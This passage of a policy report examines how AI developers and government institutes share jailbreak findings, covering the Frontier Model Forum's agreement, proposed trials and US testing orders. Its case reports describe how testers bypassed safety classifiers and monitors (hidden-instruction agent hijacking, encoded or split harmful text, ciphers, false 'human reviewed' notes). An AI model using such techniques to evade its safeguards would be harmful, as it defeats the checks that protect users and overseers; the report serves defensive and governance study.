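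Access is another difficulty for this kind of exchange. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that Anthropic soon afterwards withdrew access from another team at OpenAI, accusing the company of breaking a rule against using Claude to improve competing products. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder, said the two events were unrelated. A company that lets a rival query its model more freely gives it a chance to learn things unrelated to safety. Sending the rival a jailbreak carries less of that risk.

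Developers can also test each other's public models without an agreement. In 2026 Anthropic published simulations on models from six developers, including itself, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. With an agreement, the tester also gets relaxed safeguards and possibly a promise that the developer will respond to its findings.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares defences built through closed sharing with defences built after public release. The competitions tested whether attacks on one model also work on others, but not whether recipients repaired their models. The filter experiments did measure repairs, but no companies shared findings in them. Members of the FMF exchange collections of jailbreaks, but outsiders cannot tell how much this has improved the members' defences.

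Researchers could begin, without releasing anything, by training one filter on a developer's own findings and published attacks, then a second on the same material plus other developers' confidential findings. An independent team would attack both filters with new jailbreaks. Any difference in how well the filters blocked them would be the extra protection that sharing provides. Material for such a test exists. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bounty programme, the UK and US institutes and published papers. Most came from experienced red-teamers rather than the academic literature.

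Comparing closed sharing with publication would take a randomised trial. A coordinator would collect jailbreaks that nobody had published and group them by technique, because a defence against one version also protects against its relatives. It would then assign each technique at random to one of four treatments:

- The coordinator tells nobody, so developers have only their own testers and the existing literature.
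- Participating developers receive the technique in confidence.
- Participating developers and vetted academic defenders receive it in confidence.
- The coordinator publishes it, after a short warning to developers.

Independent testers would try fresh variants of each technique on each developer's model, without knowing which treatment the technique had received. They would do this before the trial and again after a week, a month, three months and a year, because academic defences take time to build and publish. They would also measure how many harmless requests each model refused, since a developer could block any jailbreak by refusing nearly everything. The testers should also test models from vendors outside the channel, which would benefit from publication but not from closed sharing.

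The coordinator could not ethically publish a working method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon for the sake of a trial. It could limit the trial to less dangerous techniques, or use private copies of the models and let a large group of researchers stand in for the public. But less dangerous techniques may not be typical of the findings that firms most want to keep secret, and a trial on private copies could not measure how much criminals gain from publication.

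Finding enough separate techniques could be just as hard. Suppose 50% of techniques still worked after a month under one treatment and 30% under another. The trial would need about 93 techniques per treatment to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. If sharing findings reduced the proportion from 50% to 10%, about 20 per treatment would be enough. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts in their competition into only 27 strategies, so even a trial designed to detect a very large effect would need findings from many sources.

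Future competitions offer a cheaper alternative. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their competition every quarter and already decide which attacks each developer receives. For one round, they could withhold a random selection of attacks from each developer, then test whether the developer's next model resisted the attacks it had been sent better than the withheld ones. They could also give each developer a random selection of the attacks on its rivals' models and test in the same way whether one company's findings had protected another's model.

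## Company documents: what Frontier Model Forum members exchange

Nearly everything the public knows about what Frontier Model Forum (FMF) members exchange comes from the FMF itself, in a few short papers and its director's testimony to Congress.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) launched in July 2023 with a mandate to set up secure ways for companies, governments and other interested groups to share information about AI risks. It began with material that its members were publishing anyway. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* mentions early briefings on several jailbreaks that Anthropic published and on OpenAI's threat intelligence reports, which describe how people misuse its models. The FMF helped notify researchers at the other member firms.

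The briefings covered material meant for publication, so they did not test whether rivals would trust each other with secrets. Their main use was to get findings to people who could act on them, since an engineer whose model has the same weakness may never read a competitor's paper. Rivals may also have heard a few days before the public, but the FMF doesn't say whether they did.

### The March 2025 agreement

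The move from published findings to confidential ones took about a year. Experts and lawyers from the member firms had to work out with the FMF what the firms could share and what legal protection they would have. All the members signed the resulting agreement, which the FMF announced on 28 March 2025. The agreement is voluntary, and the FMF describes it as enabling members to share, not obliging them to, so a member that withholds a serious jailbreak does not seem to violate it.

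The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended functioning. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the material a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. A member might share the identity of a hacking group, its method of attack or the technical traces it left.
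- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or operating autonomously.

One red-team finding can fall into two of these categories. In the invented case at the start, Developer A's tester found a way of framing requests that got A's chatbot to help break into computer networks. The framing is a vulnerability, and the quality of the chatbot's help is evidence of a capability. Rivals need only the framing to start repairing their own models. If A also describes how good the help was, it reveals how advanced its model is, which it may be much less willing to share.

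The FMF calls the sharing narrow in scope and says its purpose is to deal with major threats to the public and the country, such as weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks. The first category, vulnerabilities, looks broader than that, because almost any jailbreak interferes with a model's intended functioning. A jailbreak that makes a chatbot write convincing scam emails would count as a vulnerability but probably wouldn't fit the stated purpose, so other members might never hear of it through the FMF.

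### One jailbreak and nine permitted uses

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine purposes for which a recipient may use what it receives. The table gives an example of what Developer B could do for each purpose if Developer A sent B its jailbreak, along with the prompts and the chatbot's harmful answers.

| Permitted use | What B could do with A's jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Search its records for the framing and profile the attackers who use it |
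| Safe development of models | Generate similar prompts and train its model to refuse them |
| Incident response | Plan what to do if someone uses the framing in a real attack |
| Model evaluations | Add the prompts to the safety tests for each new model |
| Safeguards | Train a classifier to block the framing |
| Safety research | Study why the framing works |
| Safety guidance development | Revise its internal rules on questions about network security |
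| Monitoring and detection systems | Set an alert for accounts that try the framing repeatedly |
| Vulnerability assessments | Run the prompts on its own products and repair any that fail |

Several of these categories overlap, and together they mean that B may use the jailbreak only to make AI safer or more secure. Recipients may not use the information outside the listed categories, even for purposes the brief doesn't name. For example, B could not train its model on the harmful answers to make it better at breaking into networks, tell customers that A's chatbot had failed, or use the finding to decide when to launch a competing product.

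Some uses are harder to classify. B may build a test from A's material to find out how dangerous its own model is, but B's engineers could use the same test to measure their progress in making the model better at hacking. B may also want to try the prompts on a model from Developer C. The heading for vulnerability assessments covers only an organisation's own systems, while the one for evaluations has no such limit. Safety research is a permitted use, and the brief mentions enabling independent evaluations, but it doesn't explain whether B could give the prompts to a university group.

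A would also have trouble discovering a breach. If B's next model were unusually good at attacking networks, A could not tell whether its own material had contributed. None of the FMF's papers on the agreement describes an audit or a penalty. The FMF says the exchange brings together the teams who build technical defences. This offers some protection, because those teams are less likely than sales or product staff to have a commercial use for what they learn. But they still work for competing companies and cannot simply forget what they learn about a rival's capabilities.

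### What the FMF says the exchange has achieved

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has reported results twice. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, its February 2026 update, lists security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols among the things members have shared. It describes this information as having "supported firms' efforts" to make their models safer. The May brief makes a stronger claim, crediting the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". The stronger claim may reflect progress in the three months between them, but neither paper gives an example of an improvement.

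The most specific result of the agreement is guidance the FMF developed on how models should respond to dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, along with datasets for testing the models. Dual-use prompts are requests that could come from an honest user or an attacker, such as a question about how a known software flaw works.

Developers agree that a model should resist an obvious jailbreak, but they can reasonably disagree about dual-use prompts, and a firm that refuses too many of these may lose customers to one that refuses fewer. Common guidance may be valuable because it would reduce the commercial pressure to answer them. It would also need more legal care than sharing a jailbreak, since competitors would be agreeing on how their products behave.

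None of the papers reports how many findings were exchanged, how many came from each member, how many of the shared jailbreaks worked on a recipient's model, or how long recipients took to repair their models. These figures would help show whether the exchange suffers from the problems the economic models predict. If one firm supplied nearly everything, the others would be free-riding. If members sent many routine jailbreaks but none that exposed a serious failure, they would probably be withholding the findings they had most to lose by sharing.

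Refusals to share are harder to count, because even the FMF cannot know about a finding that a member never mentions. Counting them would require comparing each firm's internal red-team records with what it sent. The FMF's executive director confirmed to Congress in June 2026 that all six members had signed the agreement, but this shows only that they are able to take part, and they could be contributing very unequally.

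The director's testimony also gives a reason to be careful with counts. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) advised that channels for frontier AI risks should focus on "signal rather than volume", so that important warnings do not get lost. A firm could inflate its total by sending fifty variants of one jailbreak. A better measure would be the proportion of shared findings that led to a repair, along with the typical time between sharing and repair. If members had repaired 30 of 40 weaknesses within a month, for example, the FMF could publish that figure without helping any attacker.

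The FMF's papers are first-hand evidence, since the organisation built the channel. If it had misdescribed the agreement, any of its six members could easily have contradicted it. So there is little reason to doubt that the agreement exists, that all six signed it, or that they have exchanged jailbreaks.

The claim that this made their models safer has much weaker support. The FMF depends on the industry for support and has the US tax status of a business association. It has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole declined to advocate specific measures. But he urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, and the FMF runs one of them. Both the FMF and its members look better if voluntary sharing works.

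Even if the claim is true, the effect could be small. A firm might use a rival's finding to block a jailbreak in May that its own testers would have found in June. Members could measure the effect privately by training filters with and without the shared findings, as described earlier, and would need to publish only the difference in how many attacks the filters blocked.

Membership does not seem to guarantee a robust model. Google had belonged to the exchange for more than a year when outside testers found many universal jailbreaks for its Gemini 3.1 Pro in August 2026. The same testers found none for models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are also members. This is weak evidence against the exchange, since Gemini might have been more vulnerable without it, but stronger evidence that members do not quickly bring each other up to the same standard.

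### Reasons for a narrow and secret channel

The FMF defends the narrow scope mainly on practical grounds. It believes that firms will keep taking part only if what they receive helps the people building defences. With a vaguer mandate, members could send each other too many reports that lack context, and important findings could reach nobody because no one was responsible for receiving them. The FMF adds that the risks it chose are hard to handle through channels designed for AI in general.

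The worry about volume is reasonable, given the flood of reports Stanley describes in open-source software, but it is a better argument for sorting findings by severity than for excluding whole subjects. A jailbreak that works on every model and produces convincing fraud at scale could deserve attention sooner than a weak one related to chemistry.

Secrecy keeps information hazards from spreading and protects firms' intellectual property. Firms already have fears that make them hold back, and the FMF adds the concern that joining an exchange could trigger a legal duty to report incidents.

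These are good reasons to withhold the jailbreaks themselves, and often the name of the firm whose model failed, but they are less convincing as reasons to withhold totals. Because the FMF has only six members, a total can hint at which firm's model failed. If the FMF reported three new jailbreaks related to biological weapons in a month when only one member had launched a model, people would guess whose model it was. Annual figures would mostly avoid this problem.

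### Plans to admit other companies and governments

The channel is still narrower than the 2023 mandate, which included governments and other interested groups. In February 2026 the FMF said it intended to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. It also planned to set up further secure channels with governments and others "as needed", and to pass on some tools it considers too sensitive to publish. In May it was still "working to" include other companies and to "explore" sharing with governments.

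There is no public sign that either expansion has happened. In a copy of the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page archived in June, the news list ends with the May brief. No report of a non-member joining had appeared by early December 2026.

xAI is an obvious candidate, given how many universal jailbreaks testers found for Grok 4.5 and how little response Barton-Cooper's report received. If it joined, it would receive attacks that probably work on its model, and its rivals would know whom to contact there.

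Existing members might get less from xAI in return, since attacks first found on Grok 4 rarely worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A firm with a robust model would then want xAI as a member only if it valued safety across the industry or feared that a scandal at xAI would damage everyone. The FMF says it wants to raise the baseline of safety knowledge across the industry, which is a reason of the first kind.

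Governments already receive information from developers separately from the FMF's agreement. Meserole told Congress that many developers have their own voluntary channels with the US government, including with CAISI, and described the FMF's agreement as one among its members. An official who hears about the same weakness from two developers has to work out that the reports match. A joint report through the FMF could make this clear from the start. It could also make firms more cautious, and Meserole asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export control law and on when agencies might have to make voluntary submissions public.

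### The planned standards body

Three of the FMF's members have been planning another organisation. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed the talks in September 2026. According to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers.

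OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the work had begun several weeks earlier, according to *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's questions.

Most of the other details come from unnamed people who spoke to one news outlet. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the body would have no government oversight and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that this name is tentative and that the companies originally wanted federal oversight. They dropped the idea after a draft executive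 order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

李 gives a fuller summary of the same reporting in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article in Chinese. According to 李, the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed new regulation, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe voluntary safety commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a few days later, on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

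李 reports that the new body would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety incidents, specify how they should carry out their existing promises, and accredit auditors. Unlike the work of the FMF's channel, none of this involves exchanging jailbreaks. But an accredited auditor with access to a company's internal records could check whether the company had shared its serious findings and fixed the weaknesses that others reported to it, which the FMF's papers do not show. The reported plans do not include this task.

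The body's membership is undecided, as is whether it would test models itself. Some planners think CAISI has too few resources to test frontier models adequately, but they have not settled how to divide the work. Meta and many developers of open-source models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments. Meta belongs to the FMF, so it could receive its rivals' jailbreaks through the FMF while remaining outside the new body's standards.

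The comparison with FINRA also has limits. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the industry, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it. Stan notes that the AI body's enforcement powers remain undefined. Without such powers or a supervisor, it would depend on its members' goodwill, much as the FMF does. One person who had worked with the FMF told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating new organisations, which may not solve the underlying problem. By early December 2026 there was no report that the body had launched, although the companies still had time to meet their target.

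## Case reports: government testers and developers in 2025

Public accounts of what government institutes tell developers are more specific than anything the FMF has published about its members. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses that CAISI and UK AISI had privately reported to them, and explained how they had responded. Both companies had given the institutes access voluntarily. The institutes published short statements later that month.

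### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, carries out tasks for a user by operating a computer and visiting websites, including sites where the user has logged in. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to learn how the system worked, and CAISI's team attacked the product after its release. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI found two new security flaws. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could access during a session and to pose as the user on other websites.

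CAISI's team at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because the product's other protections blocked them. It then combined them with agent hijacking, which uses hidden instructions like those in the second attack competition. The combined attack got past OpenAI's protections, several of which were AI systems themselves, and worked about half the time. A tester who knew only conventional security might have given up after the first assessment, and one who knew only machine learning would probably have missed the software flaws. CAISI also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

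OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of receiving the report. It could move this fast partly because it runs the agent on its own servers, so a single change protects every user. The attack also depended on ordinary software flaws, so the case is weak evidence of how quickly a developer can repair a jailbreak. OpenAI doesn't explain which part of the attack it blocked. If it fixed only the software flaws, an attacker who could still hijack the agent might look for other flaws to use with it.

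This is good evidence that an outside tester can find flaws a developer has missed, since these had survived OpenAI's own testing and were in a product people were using. It is less clear whether anyone else benefited. Hijacking is a problem for every company that sells agents, but neither OpenAI nor CAISI has said whether rivals heard about the attack.

### OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse

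UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special versions of the system to follow up on what the testers found.

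OpenAI gave the testers several things that an ordinary user never gets:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released
- versions of its models with some of the guardrails removed
- its internal policy on what counts as biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations for danger
- tests with particular protections switched off, including the system that bans accounts

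A tester who can read a monitor's reasoning knows why it blocked a prompt. Switching off one protection lets the tester examine the next, which the first might otherwise hide.

UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or by training its classifiers further. Several of the reported weaknesses were configuration errors that let harmful material enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. Better classifiers would not have fixed these errors, because the material never reached the classifiers. The testers found them by attacking the whole product and not just the model.

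UK AISI also used manual and automated methods to find a set of universal jailbreaks that worked against the monitors. OpenAI used this set to improve the monitors and to measure the improvement. Testing the monitors on the same attacks used to improve them tends to overstate the improvement. OpenAI published no scores for these attacks or for new ones.

OpenAI reports UK AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, universal jailbreaks still existed, but finding one took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. A real attacker would therefore probably lose their account before succeeding. This is plausible, but UK AISI worked with bans switched off, so its testers did not have to evade them. A determined attacker might open new accounts, in which case bans would make the attack slower and more expensive but might not prevent it.

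### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are the filters that Anthropic uses to block harmful requests and answers, and they can stop an answer partway through. They are named after a written "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generates examples from this list to train the filters. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, describes Anthropic's early two-month test of a prototype, in which participants tried to get a protected Claude model to answer ten forbidden questions. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it produced detailed answers to all ten.

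CAISI and UK AISI attacked several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, including those on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before the models were released. They found weaknesses before and after deployment. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives five examples.

| What the testers found | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| False notes in the text, such as a claim that a person had already reviewed it, got past the classifiers | Patched the weakness |
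| A universal jailbreak encoded harmful conversations so that the classifiers did not recognise them | Restructured its safeguards |
| Ciphers and substituted characters disguised harmful requests | Improved its detection of disguised content |
| Universal jailbreaks hid harmful text, for example by splitting it into harmless-looking pieces | Made targeted changes to the filters |
| An automated system turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was still using the result to improve its safeguards in September 2025 |

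The first and second examples show why some findings need a patch and others a redesign. A developer can train a filter to ignore false claims about the text it is checking. Encoding is harder to stop, because an attacker whose code stops working can invent another. A filter that checks only the encoded answer may also find gibberish, since the key is elsewhere in the conversation. Anthropic decided that blocking the one jailbreak would not be enough and restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attacks.

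A finding like this could be more useful to a rival than dozens of variants of a known jailbreak, because the rival's filters may have the same structural weakness. Anthropic's brief public description is enough to prompt a rival to check its own filters, but not enough for academic researchers to test a defence.

Anthropic's post is less precise than OpenAI's. It doesn't say how many weaknesses the institutes reported, which institute found which, how long repairs took, or how often the attacks worked before and after the repairs.

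Later results suggest that the defences improved, though not permanently. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that in January 2026 Anthropic's latest defences withstood more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak. In February UK AISI announced a new automated attack that it says generates universal jailbreaks "against the best defended systems". AISI published the method, so even a government tester that works closely with developers does not keep all its findings confidential.

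### Access, repeated contact and retesting

Both companies say the institutes found more because they had deep access. Anthropic supplied versions of its system ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop an attack on the easiest version and then adapt it to each added layer. It also let them see the classifiers' scores as they worked. Suppose a classifier blocks anything that scores above 0.5, and rewording a prompt lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.6. An ordinary user would see two refusals and might give up, while a tester with the scores would know the rewording had helped.

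Deep access also has drawbacks. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder to find for attackers without the institute's access and expertise, so a developer could spend time on weaknesses that few people would exploit. A leak from the institute would also be more serious. Anthropic gave the testers details of how its safeguards were designed and a record of known vulnerabilities, which together could help an attacker more than a single jailbreak.

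Repeated contact let the testers build on what they had learned. Anthropic was in touch with the institutes daily during critical periods and says that long collaborations uncover more complex vulnerabilities than single evaluations do. OpenAI draws the same conclusion. Its public examples partly support this, because the CAISI team needed time to see that two apparently harmless flaws could be part of a serious attack.

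Retesting matters because a repair may block the exact prompts in a report but not slight variations. The developer can write variations itself, but its engineers may miss the same ones they missed when designing the repair. Testers who discovered the original attack are well placed to look for versions that still work. In UK AISI's work with OpenAI, each round of attacks also tested the previous round of repairs.

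It is hard to say which of these features contributed most, because the companies usually provided them together. A simpler arrangement, such as frequent retesting with only ordinary access, might have achieved much of the same result, but none of the published cases includes a test of this.

*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, a UK AISI researcher who worked with both companies, gives a rough idea of how much safeguards have improved. Davies compares two models released six months apart. The team broke the first in about 10 minutes with an already public attack, but the second took more than seven hours. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in safeguards rather than to the models becoming more intelligent.

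The gains were also uneven. One model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. This fits the idea that the institutes' testing helped, since they had concentrated on biological safeguards, but so had the companies. OpenAI counts more than 5,000 hours of other testing of its biological safeguards, so UK AISI's reports may explain only a small part of the difference. Davies says the team had broken every model it had tried.

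### Similar cases in 2026

Two of OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its new models, show that the exchange with UK AISI continued in 2026 and moved into cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them, and also in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI made several changes, but the version it sent back for testing had a configuration problem, so UK AISI could not verify the final safeguards. OpenAI released the model in April without that verification.

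This case shows why retesting matters. UK AISI had found a serious weakness and OpenAI had responded, but nobody outside OpenAI could say whether the response worked. According to the card, the final safeguards blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from other external testers' separate campaigns, but that result does not show whether they also blocked UK AISI's attacks.

For the next model, UK AISI and OpenAI completed several rounds of testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, apparently without making the model less capable. By the July launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks in the reports, but UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

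In 2025 OpenAI reported that universal jailbreaks had become difficult to find by the end of the process, but in 2026 the testers were still finding them within hours. The comparison isn't exact, because the subject had changed from biology to cybersecurity and the testers' methods had improved. Still, it suggests that rapid exchange can lead to fixes for particular weaknesses without making the next one much harder to find.

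OpenAI also gave deep access to four private red-teaming organisations, which tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month. They could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see how the classifiers labelled each attempt. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch. Private organisations can therefore do this work too, although government testers' knowledge of national security may help them choose which attacks to pursue.

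The card gives before-and-after figures for only one attack, the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's own automated search. With all safeguards active, the attack initially succeeded on 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, and on none after further repairs. Comparable figures for UK AISI's jailbreaks would show whether the repairs worked.

UK AISI had similar success with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's documentation, which CNAS cites, the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Yet Anthropic wrote at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Both statements could be true if the institute's jailbreak covered a narrower range of tasks or worked only on an earlier version of the safeguards.

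Anthropic and the administration disagreed over Amazon's finding about the same model. Anthropic called the finding a potential narrow jailbreak and said it had received only "verbal evidence", while the administration said it came from a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS argues that the government needed a standing process for such reports, in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and assess its severity before officials decided how to respond.

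That proposal would have addressed the main weakness in the episode. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with weaker models only after the government had restricted access. All of the weaker models could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of an exploit. An independent team could have made that comparison before the restriction. Testing a finding on several companies' models would also show which other developers needed to know about it.

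Access can also lapse. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that UK AISI did not get to test the model behind Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 before its release. The institute could still look for problems afterwards, but its findings could no longer change the safeguards before launch. Anthropic had praised early and repeated testing a year before, so an exchange may end even when the company believes it is valuable.

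### Why the published cases may be unrepresentative

The September 2025 accounts are less independent than they look. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" but refers readers to the companies' posts for details. The AI Security Institute does the same. The institutes would probably have objected to a plainly false account, so their endorsement makes the basic facts credible. But the companies chose which findings to describe, and neither institute published its own list.

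All the parties had reasons to choose successes to report. The companies wanted to show that their products were safe and that voluntary cooperation worked. The institutes needed the companies' goodwill to keep their access, and could use the results to justify their budgets. Any of them would have found it awkward to write about a finding that a developer rejected, a repair that took six months or a dispute over severity.

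OpenAI, for example, says it assessed more than a dozen reports and decided how to respond, and that some led to each kind of repair. It does not say how many led to no change. The 2026 system cards include more unfavorable findings, including a failed verification and jailbreaks in every round. But they still come from the developer, and the Amazon dispute became public only after the government took drastic action.

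These case reports also lack a comparison group. The ChatGPT Agent flaws were in a released product, so OpenAI's testers had missed them, but another researcher might have reported them a week later. The evidence for UK AISI's contribution to the biological safeguards is weaker, because OpenAI was still developing many of them and might have found the same weaknesses before launch.

Developers could provide some of the missing evidence by publishing how many of an institute's findings they already knew about. Software bug bounty programmes routinely mark reports of known bugs as duplicates. If UK AISI sent 15 reports and OpenAI's own testers had already recorded 12 of the weaknesses, the institute would have found three new ones and independently confirmed the other 12. OpenAI could publish those numbers without describing any of the attacks.

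## Official terms: what governments receive and pass on

CAISI's access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models began with agreements the two companies signed in 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, NIST would get each company's "major new models" before and after their public release. The agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not include every leading developer.

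On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements, which a spokesperson described as "ongoing" under updated memorandums of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) concluded that every major US frontier lab now took part, although neither Meta nor Amazon was on the list.

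By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers sometimes supplied versions with reduced safeguards, which let testers see what a model could do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards. If Developer A's chatbot refuses to write an attack program, a tester learns little about whether it could write one. Testers looking for jailbreaks also need the full product, because a version with reduced safeguards cannot show how hard the full safeguards are to bypass.

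CAISI also has a weak position within the government. It has no permanent legal standing, and Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the director's job after four days when White House officials raised concerns about ties to Anthropic. A developer handing over a dangerous model has to consider who might run the office next year.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gave security agencies a larger part in testing. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the process:

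1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop classified benchmarks, which are secret tests of a model's ability to carry out advanced cyber operations.
2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
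4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which may come before the public release, though many summaries describe them as a period before public release. If Developer A planned to give its model to electricity companies on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government's access could begin on 2 August. An earlier draft would have asked for up to 90 days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

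UK AISI found a serious jailbreak in GPT-5.5 within hours, but its rounds of attack and repair with OpenAI in 2025 took months, so 30 days may be too short to test the fixes. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so being unusually helpful with biological weapons would not by itself qualify a model.

The order requires "appropriate" protection for confidentiality and intellectual property, including limits on how the government uses what it receives. But it creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer would need a separate agreement to make those protections enforceable. Agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not oblige an agency to report a weakness to the developer, or the developer to fix it.

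The order also created a clearinghouse to check software vulnerabilities, set priorities and help distribute patches. If Developer A's model discovers a flaw in a web browser, the clearinghouse could coordinate the repair. Handling a jailbreak of the model itself is not clearly part of the clearinghouse's job, so Developers B and C could not rely on it for a warning. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

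CAISI does not appear in the order, although the agencies must consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director. Some officials thought the order gave CAISI's existing work to a new group, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was likely to keep testing models and working with other agencies, but it was unclear whether it could still publish its findings.

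### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the detailed rules for voluntary access by the order's 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the administration would not disclose what was in the rules or who had seen them. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with selected companies.

The public knows about the framework only through people who attended those meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit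 models close to their final form.

When testers review a nearly finished model, their results apply to what customers will use, but the developer has less time to redesign a safeguard if the tests reveal a structural weakness, such as the one that led Anthropic to restructure its classifiers. Excluding open models leaves a larger gap, because their developers cannot repair them after release.

The White House has said little about why the framework is secret. It declined to comment for Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, which noted that the order explicitly classifies only the benchmarking process. Secrecy makes sense for the benchmarks because, if they were public, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments could see which abilities worried US agencies. The reason for keeping rules on confidentiality or the length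 of a review secret is less clear.

Critics from different political camps have objected. More than 25 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House in September to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy favours the largest labs, because officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports another concern, that companies that were not briefed might decline to join reviews they knew too little about.

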